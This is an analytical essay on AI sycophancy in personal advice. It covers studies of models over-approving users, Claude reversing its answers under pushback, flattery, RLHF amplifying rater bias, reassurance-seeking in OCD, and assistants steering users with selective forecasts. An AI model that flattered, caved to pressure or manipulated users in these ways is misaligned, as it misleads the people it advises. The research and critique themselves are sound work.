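
Forum votes don't settle what is right and wrong. The voters hear only one side, and they may be harsher than most people or have different norms. The researchers acknowledge this, and report that their finding held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. That makes it less likely that the result depends on the habits of one website's users, but the workers were also outsiders to the conflict.

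Meng questioned the study's method and interpretation in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their reply, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as neutral. They leave open whether the models would differ more or less from people close to the user.

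The models' 51% approval rate on the 2,000 posts shows that they reproduced the forum's verdicts poorly, but not that they were biased towards the user. The researchers picked these posts because the forum had condemned the people who wrote them, so a model could disagree with the forum only by being too lenient. A coin toss would have approved of about half. The general requests are better evidence of bias, because people approved in 39% of those cases and the models could have erred in either direction.

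A test that depends less on the forum gives a model the same conflict twice, once as told by each party. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls siding with both the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that models sometimes validate both sides. But clearing both parties isn't always inconsistent. An assistant could reasonably tell the user that she wasn't selfish to take the trip, and tell her friend that it wasn't unreasonable to be hurt. The test works best on conflicts where somebody must be at fault.

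Researchers disagree about what else to count as sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for social sycophancy, measures, among other things, whether a reply validates the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026) objects that flattery and appropriate warmth both raise the score. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. They mostly agreed that flattery and unwarranted praise are sycophantic, but were divided over softened feedback and a comforting tone. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. ELEPHANT rated Gemini the least sycophantic model it tested, while a benchmark of whether models give in to factual challenges rated Gemini the most sycophantic.

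The reply "That sounds like a hard choice" would count as validation on some scales, but it wouldn't tell the wedding user anything false about her conduct or her friend.

### What approval does to the reader

The *Science* article also reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dilemma adapted from the forum, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

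| Experiment | People | In the right, after approval | Willing to repair, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use. Participants in these chats knew far more about the conflict than they told the AI, which may have made them harder to sway.

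In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which might explain part of the difference. An assistant that discusses only whether the user was entitled to take the work trip gives her little reason to think about what her friend wants from her.

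All of these figures compare approval with criticism. The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. So they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people less willing to apologise and how much came from criticism making them more willing. An approving reply might dissuade a user who would otherwise have apologised, or it might have no effect.

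### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall rate doesn't contradict the much higher figures in *Science*, because most people who ask for guidance haven't done something that a forum would condemn, and the classifier also counted other behavior, such as praise out of proportion to an idea's merit.

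Claude sided with the user too readily in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user didn't. Anthropic gives two reasons why the rate was high in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back more often in those conversations (21%, against an average of 15%), and Claude is more likely to give way under pressure.

Extra pushback alone can't explain much of the higher rate in relationship conversations. If they had the same two rates as the whole sample, 18% with pushback and 9% without, their overall rate would be about 11%, not 25%. Something else must matter, possibly that the user gives a one-sided account of somebody who isn't there. Anthropic's example of a bad reply is telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. A question about whether to change careers usually doesn't involve an absent person to blame.

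The comparison between 18% and 9% isn't evidence that pushback causes sycophancy. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that check only if someone challenges it. Users may also push back most in the cases that are hardest to judge.

Two cases show the behaviour more clearly than the rates do. In the first, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one answer, then reversed itself when the user objected. The reversal was worse than either answer alone because the user had given no new evidence about how the recipient would react. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, separated the texts from the user's anxiety. In the second case, a user wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6's answer was excessively flattering.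 Claude Mythos Preview, also a later model, declined to give an estimate because it didn't have enough information.

Anthropic changed the training between these models. It identified ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded both against Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

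To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas, although the artificial conversations were all about relationships.

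Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new conversations. Many things change between one model and the next, and the company didn't train an otherwise identical version of Opus 4.7 without them. Claude also graded the replies in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the test, so the improvement may partly reflect the new models learning to write replies that Claude graders score highly. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand.

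### Training on approval

The most common explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people slightly prefer to hear that they were right, the assistant learns to tell them so.

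There is good evidence that people prefer replies that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues of comparisons collected by Anthropic. People were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs. *ELEPHANT* found that such datasets also reward social sycophancy. In the *Science* experiments, people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. According to Stanford, they also rated the approving and critical AIs as equally objective, so a developer couldn't rely on users to notice the difference.

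*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tries to explain how training can make a model more sycophantic than the preferences it learned from. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to tell the wedding user "You did nothing wrong" or "She may be hurt, so you should call her", and people prefer the first reply 60% of the time. The odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In a standard simplified model of this training,

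new odds = old odds × 1.5^k

where k is how strongly the developer optimises for the predicted preference. If k is 1, the assistant ends up giving the approving reply 60% of the time, exactly as often as people prefer it. If k is 5, it does so 88% of the time. A mild preference among the raters has become a strong habit in the assistant.

Assistants don't have to be sycophantic, because the same calculation favors frankness if graders prefer the frank reply. Anthropic was attempting roughly this with its artificial conversations.

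### What the model takes the user to want

A model might also approve because it treats a question about conduct as a request for comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user wanted. On personal questions, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the answers. One message began, "I felt left out when my friend didn't invite me to her wedding". Meta's Llama-70B answered that this user was most likely hurt and wanted to hear that the feelings were normal.

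What a model writes about its assumptions may have little to do with how it produces a reply. To check, Cheng and colleagues looked inside two Llama models. A model represents a message internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict from those numbers how strongly a model would say that the user is seeking, for example, emotional support. Each probe gives a direction, v, along which the predicted score rises. They then changed the model's internal state, h, while it was writing:

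h(steered) = h + αv

When the researchers strengthened the assumptions that they expected to increase sycophancy (positive α), the replies validated users more and became less direct. Weakening those assumptions (negative α) had the opposite effect. It was harder to stop the models accepting a user's questionable description of events, and steering them to assume that the user wanted information or practical help reduced this only slightly. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, steering a model to assume that users wanted objectivity made its replies less direct.

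This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened and the replies changed. Still, they caution that a direction may capture some related feature of the language instead of the assumption itself. They also trained many of the probes to predict, from Llama's internal numbers, how another model such as GPT-4o described the user.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) complicates the explanation. Kumar et al. trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on documents that described AI users as having different motives. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users was more likely to describe people as wanting validation, and it also tended to describe users as manipulative. Yet it was the least sycophantic copy on all three ELEPHANT measures in the study. A model may offer comfort to users who seem to want it only if it also treats that wish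 as innocent.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models apply the norms of human conversation to users who expect something more objective from an AI. They showed people 50 questions from the forum. When the questions were presented as addressed to other humans, 68% of the responses said that the asker mainly wanted validation or emotional support. When people imagined putting the same questions to an AI, 54% said they would expect that kind of support. The difference is real but modest, and more than half of the responses chose support even with an AI. People were also asked what they would *expect* from an AI, which may differ from what they want. For the wedding user, the evidence favours finding out whether she wants support or a more objective answer, rather than assuming either.

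### Statements, questions and a warm manner

The wording of a user's message also affects how much an assistant sides with them. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers rewrote each question as ten statements that made or denied the same claim with varying confidence, then gave every version to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and the scores rose further when the user said "I believe" or "I am convinced".

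Some of that gap is built into the comparison, because a neutral question contains no opinion for a model to agree with. In a more convincing second experiment, Dubois and colleagues kept the user's statement but told the model to rephrase it as a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. In its summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that the study used single artificial messages and that some validation may be appropriate in real conversations.

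When the wedding user writes "I'm convinced they'll all think I'm selfish", agreeing with her would confirm her fear, while flattering her would mean telling her she has nothing to worry about. Dubois and colleagues scored agreement, flattery and validation together, so we can't predict from their results which response she would get. Asking "Will they think I'm selfish?" instead would at least give the model less to defer to.

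A warm manner can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad.

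Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, and these cold models mostly stayed as accurate as before. So the loss of accuracy probably came from the warmth rather than from retraining itself. Most of their evidence concerns facts such as medical knowledge, where an error is easy to spot. They report only early evidence that the warm models also approved of users too readily when giving personal advice.

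Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training a model for warmth changes what it says. The *Science* experiments kept the verdict of a reply the same and changed only its tone, and a warm tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. These results are compatible, because warmth can make a model more likely to give a false answer without making that answer more persuasive.

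People also find it hard to separate empathy from sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read and rated conversations with chatbots. Chatbots that seemed more empathetic also tended to seem more sycophantic. This is a correlation between impressions, so it doesn't show that a kind reply has to flatter. A reply can be both warm and frank, as in "I'm sorry, that's a horrible choice to have to make, and I think she'll be hurt."

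### Kind to the user, harsh about the onlookers

In the tests of social disapproval, models predicted gossip, confrontation and other sanctions where people expected nothing to happen. If models side with users, we might have expected them to predict that everyone else would too.

The two findings are compatible, because an assistant can hold both that the user did nothing wrong and that her colleagues will gossip about her anyway. The findings also come from different tasks, mostly with different models. In one, somebody describes their own behaviour and asks for a judgement, while in the other, a researcher describes a stranger's behaviour and asks what observers will do. The second has no user to please, so the training and assumptions that favour approval may have much less influence there. The models' training text may also contribute, if people write sympathetically to someone who confesses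 and angrily about an offender who isn't present.

When the wedding user asks how others will judge her, the assistant might be too harsh, as on the questionnaires, or too kind, as with the forum posts. These studies can't show which is more likely, because none of them compares both kinds of answer about the same event.

A paired test could. Researchers would recruit people who had recently missed a wedding or a similar event, and privately ask the hosts and guests, with their consent, what they had thought of the absence. These answers would already exist before any model gave advice, so a forecast couldn't change the outcome. The researchers would then give a model the same facts in four ways:

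| | About a stranger | About the user |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "What share of the guests thought less of her?" | "What share of the guests thought less of me?" |
| Verdict | "Did she act selfishly?" | "Did I act selfishly?" |

Suppose 25% of the guests thought less of the person who was absent. If the model predicts 45% when that person is a stranger and 10% when she is the user, it overestimates the criticism of the stranger and underestimates the criticism of the user. The 35-point gap measures how much it softens its forecast for the user. If it predicts 45% both times but excuses only the user, its verdicts favor her but its forecasts do not. Its reply to her would then clear her of blame while exaggerating how many people blame her.

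The researchers should also give the model the same facts from the host's side. If it predicts that hardly anyone minded when the absent guest asks, but that most people did when the host asks, at least one forecast is wrong, whatever the guests thought.

Users rarely ask for a percentage, so the test would also need ordinary questions, such as "Will everyone think I'm selfish?" Readers who didn't know the outcome could then estimate from each reply what share of the guests would think so. This would catch a reply that contains no false statement but still misleads the user. The researchers should run the test in the apps people use, since *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found that the way people reach a model can change how sycophantic it is.

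## When reassurance is honest and when it harms

An assistant doesn't have to soften its forecast to comfort a worried user. A reply to the user who is missing the wedding can reassure her in three ways, which differ in what they claim about other people:

| Kind of reassurance | Example | What it claims about others |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast that is in fact good | "Most of the guests barely know you, so I doubt they'll think about it." | Most guests won't mind, for a stated reason |
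| Support | "You've been dreading this for weeks. I'm sorry the dates clashed." | Nothing |
| A promise without grounds | "I promise nobody will hold it against you." | Nobody will mind, for no stated reason |

A favorable forecast is honest if the assistant would give the same estimate to someone who wasn't upset. It can still mislead if it covers only the guests' reactions and leaves out the friend's. Expressing support doesn't require predicting anyone's opinion, so an assistant can offer it however bad the forecast is. For example, it can say, "I think she'll be hurt, and I'm sorry."

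The promise is dishonest even if it comes true, because the assistant had no reason to believe it, and OpenAI's ban on white lies rules it out. Such promises can be mistaken for support. "You have nothing to worry about" is a prediction that nobody will mind, though it sounds like a remark about the user's feelings. Clinical researchers also have trouble separating reassurance from support. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* says that the field lacks adequate definitions of the two terms, and that patients and their families often regard constant reassurance as supportive.

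### The case for comforting people beyond the evidence

Promising a user that someone will approve of her might help make it true. If she expects a friend to resent her, she may put off phoning or send a stiff apology, and the friend may conclude that she doesn't care. If the assistant convinces her that she is already forgiven, she may be warm and relaxed, and the friend may then forgive her.

Some evidence supports parts of this story. In a separate study, Carlson found that people enjoyed their relationships more when they believed the other person saw them positively. Curtis and Miller's 1986 work suggested that people who expect to be liked behave more warmly, and that others then like them more.

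Stinson and colleagues (2009), in *Deconstructing the "Reign of Error"*, tested whether people who expect acceptance tend to get it because they behave more warmly. In a correlational study, warm and friendly behaviour explained the link better than four alternatives. They then ran an experiment, which the psychologist Jeremy Dean describes in *The Acceptance Prophecy*. Twenty-eight men were about to meet an attractive woman. The researchers told 14 of them that she was nervous about how they would see her, and gave the other 14 only basic demographic facts about her. Observers judged the first group to be about half as nervous as the second. The first group also behaved more warmly, and a panel of observers liked them more. The information made no difference to men who already expected acceptance.

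Expecting rejection seems to affect small courtesies in particular. In an experiment in *The subjective value of a smile alters social behaviour*, people who believed their partner had rejected them returned fewer of the partner's polite smiles than people who believed their partner liked them, but about as many of the genuine ones.

Most people underestimate how much others like them (the liking gap), so a forecast more generous than the user's own may be closer to the truth. An honest forecast already accounts for this, so the liking gap doesn't justify making it more generous.

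### Would a false forecast work?

The men in Stinson's experiment learned something about the woman that made rejection seem less likely, but nobody told them she would like them. In the wedding case, an assistant could similarly point out that the friend may be dreading the conversation too, if the user has mentioned signs of it. The experiment was small, though, and concerned a first meeting, where neither person had let the other down.

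The textbook chapter *Beware of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* reports later work by Stinson and colleagues, who found that self-affirmation, or focusing on one's own strengths, improved people's sense of security in relationships and their social behaviour up to two months later. This approach requires no claim about other people. An assistant could do something similar by asking the user what she has done for her friend over ten years.

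The effect of expectations on other people is also usually small. Jussim (2015), in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, concludes from a review of the research that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting". A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let p be the chance of lasting hurt that the assistant states. Suppose the user believes it and behaves accordingly, so that the real chance becomes

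0.5 + 0.2p

If the assistant tells the user she has a 90% chance of lasting hurt, she is guarded and the real chance is 68%. If it tells her there is no chance, she is warm and the real chance falls to 50%. Only a forecast of 62.5% is still correct after she hears it. Compared with that honest forecast, the false reassurance lowers the chance of lasting hurt by 12.5 percentage points, but it is still wrong half the time. If expectations had a much stronger effect, either a gloomy or a cheerful forecast could come true once given, and the assistant could honestly choose the cheerful one. Jussim's review gives little reason to expect an effect that strong.

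The calculation also favors the false forecast, because it assumes that a user who expects no hurt will get in touch and be warm. She might just as easily decide she has no reason to phone. The experiment didn't test for this, because the men were going to talk to the woman whatever they expected.

Relationships also seem to go better when people know how the other person sees them. Carlson found that meta-accuracy predicted better relationship quality over time, even though believing they were seen positively made people enjoy their relationships more. Matera and Pirani studied 236 couples in *Metaperceptions of personality and couple satisfaction*. People who thought their partner saw them as more agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable than the partner really did were less likely to have a satisfied partner. This is a correlation, and dissatisfied partners may hide what they think.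 In a dating study reported by PsyPost, people who believed a date saw them favourably were more interested in the date, but their belief didn't make the date more interested in them.

This evidence supports encouragement that is true. The assistant could say, "I think she'll be hurt, but she'll probably take it better if you ring her yourself and say you're sorry to miss it." This gives the user a reason to be warm and prepares her in case her friend is upset.

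### Why relief fades and the question returns

Most people who ask for reassurance get an answer and move on. Clinicians worry when someone keeps asking after a clear answer, a pattern they call excessive reassurance-seeking.

Reassurance can harm people with depression partly because they don't believe it. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* summarises a theory by the psychologist James Coyne, in which a depressed person asks people close to them for reassurance to relieve guilt or a sense of worthlessness. Those people offer it at first, but the depressed person doubts that they mean it and keeps asking until the others become irritated and pull away, which seems to confirm the original fear. According to *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust in Romantic Couples*, a standard questionnaire includes items on whether respondents often check how those close to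 them truly feel, and whether those people get fed up with the checking.

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves obsessions, which are intrusive thoughts, and compulsions, which are repeated acts that relieve the distress those thoughts cause. Asking "Am I a bad person?" can be a compulsion, just as checking a lock can. Asking for reassurance can also shift some of the responsibility to whoever answers. If the assistant says that missing a friend's wedding is fine and the friend is devastated, the user can feel only partly to blame.

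Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why the relief doesn't last. An answer ends the discomfort, which makes the person more likely to ask the next time they feel it. It also ends the uncertainty before the person can learn that the disaster wouldn't have happened, or that they could have tolerated not knowing. Questions about other people's opinions can easily keep this cycle going because nobody can be certain what someone else privately thinks, which always leaves room for another doubt.

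Social anxiety also involves avoidance. A user who asks an assistant whether her colleagues found her boring at lunch may feel calmer but still skip lunch the next day. Golden and Aboujaoude argue that repeated conversations with chatbots can reinforce avoidance in OCD and anxiety disorders.

Therapists encourage patients to test their fears. In exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, patients face what they are afraid of without performing the compulsion. Zaboski and colleagues describe the aim as "expectancy violation", a gap between what the patient predicts and what happens. The wedding user could write down, "If I ring her, she'll be cold and hang up within a minute," and then ring. If her friend is friendly, the user has learned it from the only person who knows. If her friend is cold, the user may still find that she can get through an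 unpleasant call. A promise from the assistant that the call will go well would weaken the test, because a friendly response would surprise her less.

*VChatter* (2025) uses chatbots in exposure therapy for social anxiety, having them play a therapist and the people in a feared situation. This could help someone rehearse, but chatbots playing other people can be too easy to win over, so a rehearsal that goes well isn't much evidence that the real conversation will.

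### When the reassurance comes from a chatbot

A chatbot will keep answering the same question long after relatives would tire of it. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She asked ChatGPT whether her emails read as aggressive, revised them and asked, "How about now?" She also uploaded text conversations to find out whether a new partner was losing interest. She felt more confident in the short term, but over about two years she lost confidence in her own judgement.

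The patient knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. She found replies more credible when they began with a warning that they would be hard to read, but she still asked, "Are you just saying that?" She felt she had to check the frank answers too, so frankness did not solve the problem for her, although the experiments on sycophantic advice might suggest that it would.

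Armstrong says this single case can't establish that ChatGPT caused the decline. The patient had sought reassurance from people long before she used it. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI and OCD and found similar behaviour, with 31 posts describing compulsions involving AI. People asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed to them, or had them make decisions. One person suspected that friends saw an improvement when the questions were just going to ChatGPT instead. Another said that AI reassurance always ended the spiral. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and didn't sample them randomly, so the counts don't show how common any of this is.

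When a user seeks reassurance from a chatbot instead of from friends, the friends may benefit, at least at first. Excessive reassurance-seeking predicts more negative and fewer positive events with peers, according to earlier research cited in *Interpersonal stress generation among young adolescents*. But a friend who answers "No, I'm not angry with you" gives the user some evidence of how that friend feels, while a chatbot can only estimate it from the user's own account.

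*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In one pattern, users treated Claude as an authority and kept asking its permission for basic decisions, over 6 to more than 100 exchanges. The paper also found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Neither finding is specific to reassurance, but the ratings are a reason not to treat a user's gratitude as proof that a reply helped.

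*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found relatively little concerning behaviour when users sought reassurance. A model played users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and a second model rated how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was. Across the vulnerabilities, ratings were lowest for simulated users with OCD. When users were grouped by what they wanted, ratings were lowest for those who mainly wanted reassurance or quick relief. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones.

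These conversations lasted at most ten turns, though, and each began afresh, so they couldn't show what happens when a user comes back every evening for a month. Ratings tended to get worse as a conversation went on. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning too, and the effect was still detectable five turns later. This suggests that it matters how an assistant handles the first few repetitions.

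No study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with what patients learn in exposure therapy, as Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge. It's also unclear whether relying on AI makes people more anxious. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI. Dependence didn't predict worse mental health, so it may be that anxious people simply use chatbots more.

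Some clinicians already advise patients to change how a chatbot answers them. The American psychiatric hospital Sheppard Pratt offers a standing instruction, written by ChatGPT, that users can give a chatbot to tell it they have OCD and ask it not to give reassurance, certainty or probability estimates. A user who uses it has therefore asked not to receive even a calibrated forecast, such as "six friends out of ten would be hurt". An assistant that follows the instruction isn't hiding anything from her, because she decided in advance, for good reasons, not to be told.

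### Users who expect the worst

Users who expect the harshest judgments may most need an honest correction and be least able to keep believing it. *Depressive Symptoms and Self-Esteem as Moderators of Metaperceptions of Social Rejection Versus Acceptance* reports that people with more depressive symptoms or lower self-esteem tended to underestimate how much new acquaintances liked them and wanted to see them again. They were also less likely to assume that the people they liked felt the same way about them. Yet once the researchers had accounted for these biases, people with low self-esteem were more accurate than people with high self-esteem.

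A user can therefore be too pessimistic about everyone and still know who thinks best of her. If the wedding user says her friend will mind far more than the cousins will, the assistant should take the comparison seriously, even if it thinks she overestimates how much they will all mind. The study involved new acquaintances, so her insight into a friend of ten years could be better or worse.

But a correction may not last. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem*, people predicted whether others would like them and then found out whether they did. The 31 participants with high self-esteem adjusted their predictions during the experiment. The 30 with low self-esteem started with lower predictions, which did not change significantly. If actual approval changes their expectations so little, an assistant's opinion that people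 probably approve may do even less. A user with low self-esteem could easily ask again an hour later, and the assistant would be wrong to conclude that it hadn't been encouraging enough.

### The fifth time in one evening

Suppose another user left a colleague's farewell drinks early. At seven o'clock he asks an assistant whether everyone thought he was rude. It replies, "I doubt it. You said goodbye to her and told her why you had to go, and people leave these things at all hours." This is a good answer because it gives a forecast with reasons and doesn't claim certainty. By half past ten he has asked four more times, though nothing new has happened.

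The forecast is as accurate as it was at seven, but he learns nothing from hearing it again, since he can scroll up and read it. He now wants certainty, which the assistant doesn't have. Repeating the answer gives him a few minutes' relief and makes a sixth question more likely.

Repetition can also mislead him about the evidence. Five replies from one model, based on one account of the evening, amount to a single opinion, though they may feel like five. He may also keep asking until he gets the answer he wants. If he stops at a reply that leaves out the doubt ("Definitely not!"), he ends with the least accurate answer he received. If each reply independently has a 20% chance of leaving out the doubt, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

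A better fifth reply would be:

> Nothing you've told me since seven has changed my answer. I can't be certain of it, and I suspect hearing it again would only help for a few minutes. Not knowing is horrible, especially late at night. Could you leave it until tomorrow? Before you go to bed, you could write down what you're afraid they'll do when they see you, and then find out whether they do it.

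The reply supports him without making another prediction, and it gives him a way to test his fear. Its first sentence is still mildly reassuring. If he had said he had OCD and asked the assistant not to reassure him, the assistant should have left that sentence out.

The assistant can't decide how to respond just from the number of times he has asked. If he asks a fifth time because the colleague has just texted "Shame you rushed off," he has new evidence and should get a new forecast. He may also be asking again because the first answer was vague. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at how someone decides to stop. A person who wants help with a task stops when it is finished, for example when the apology is written, while a person seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right.

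Refusing to engage has drawbacks too. Zaboski and colleagues warn that someone who can't get reassurance from a chatbot may turn to search engines, forums or family. They suggest that patients reduce their reassurance-seeking in steps, starting with a limit of one question, with no follow-ups and no rewording to get a more certain answer, though nobody has yet tested whether this works. The user could agree to such a limit with the assistant beforehand, when he is calmer. But if he opens a new chat for each question and the assistant has no memory of the others, it won't be able to apply the limit.

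One person in Barkhuff's sample turned to a chatbot for reassurance because they feared they might otherwise hurt themselves. If the user says anything like that, the assistant should stop discussing the party and ask whether he is safe.

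## When a forecast of others' judgement becomes manipulation

Suppose the user hasn't yet booked her flight and asks, "If I take the trip, will my friends think I'm selfish?" The assistant's answer may affect whether she goes. That alone doesn't make it manipulative, because people ask for forecasts so they can act on them. But people have also long used warnings about what friends will think to control each other. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, and one is convincing someone that her friends will disapprove of her choice, scorn her for it or even reject her.

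### Can a true forecast manipulate?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. On one account, a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. "Your colleagues will think less of you" seems to do the opposite if it is true, because it gives the user a fact to weigh against the value of the trip. On a strict reading, this account implies that a true forecast can't manipulate anyone, but it also excludes almost everything else, since even someone being guilt-tripped can still think about what to do.

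On a looser version, a manipulator either bypasses reason or subverts it, for example by exploiting a known flaw in it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment that 90% of patients survive. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10% don't survive, and she refuses it. An assistant could do the same by telling the user that one colleague in ten will think less of her, rather than that nine in ten won't.

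Gorin argues that even the looser version misses some cases. Someone who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months might spend that time giving sensible advice and sound arguments, so that the friend will believe the lie. According to Gorin, this is manipulation from the start, although the friend reasons well throughout and never hears the lie. If that is right, a company could manipulate its users by giving them accurate forecasts only to win their trust for a later sales pitch.

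The rival account is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A user can see a forecast, but may not see why the assistant chose it. If an assistant considers six groups of people and mentions only the harshest to get the user to cancel a trip, she learns that this group would disapprove but not that the assistant left out the other five. Susser and colleagues include people's tendency to follow the crowd among the weaknesses, and a forecast of other people's opinions can easily exploit it.

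The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that peer pressure is often obvious, as when teenagers urge a friend to smoke. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at hidden influence, and say that a person who notices an influence can take it into account. But noticing an influence may not be enough to resist it. A user might see that the assistant has brought up her friends' disapproval five times to wear her down, and still give in. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation too.

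It is also unclear who the manipulator would be. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional, but a model's forecasts may be too harsh even if nobody wanted them to be. Michael Klenk's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could cover such cases. It holds that a manipulator is negligent, and doesn't care whether the influence shows the other person any reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. A developer could fit that description if it knew that its assistant exaggerated disapproval and didn't fix this because worried users kept coming back.

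### Steering people with true statements

The easiest way to steer a user without saying anything false is to choose whose judgement to report. If ten people will hear about a user's trip, and each has an independent 15% chance of thinking less of her for it, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them will. A group that size will therefore usually include someone who disapproves and many who approve, so an assistant can report whichever judgement it wants her to hear.

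An assistant can also choose which facts to mention about a single person. "She was upset for weeks when her brother missed her graduation" and "She told you to take the trip" may both be true of the bride, but a user who hears only the first will expect a harder phone call with her than a user who hears only the second.

Sometimes giving a forecast at all is manipulative. If the user asks how late she can tell the caterers, she needs a date. A remark about her empty chair at the top table may be accurate, but she didn't ask about it, and its main effect is to make her ashamed. Warning her about a consequence she has overlooked is different. If she seems not to know that the bride is counting on her for a speech, the assistant should mention it once.

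The motive may also belong to the operator, meaning the company that builds a product on a model. A clothing retailer's assistant could tell a nervous customer, probably correctly, that some colleagues will notice if she wears the same suit to two conferences. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but it didn't deny that it could. An assistant wouldn't need to detect insecurity, because users who ask how others will judge them say outright what they are insecure about.

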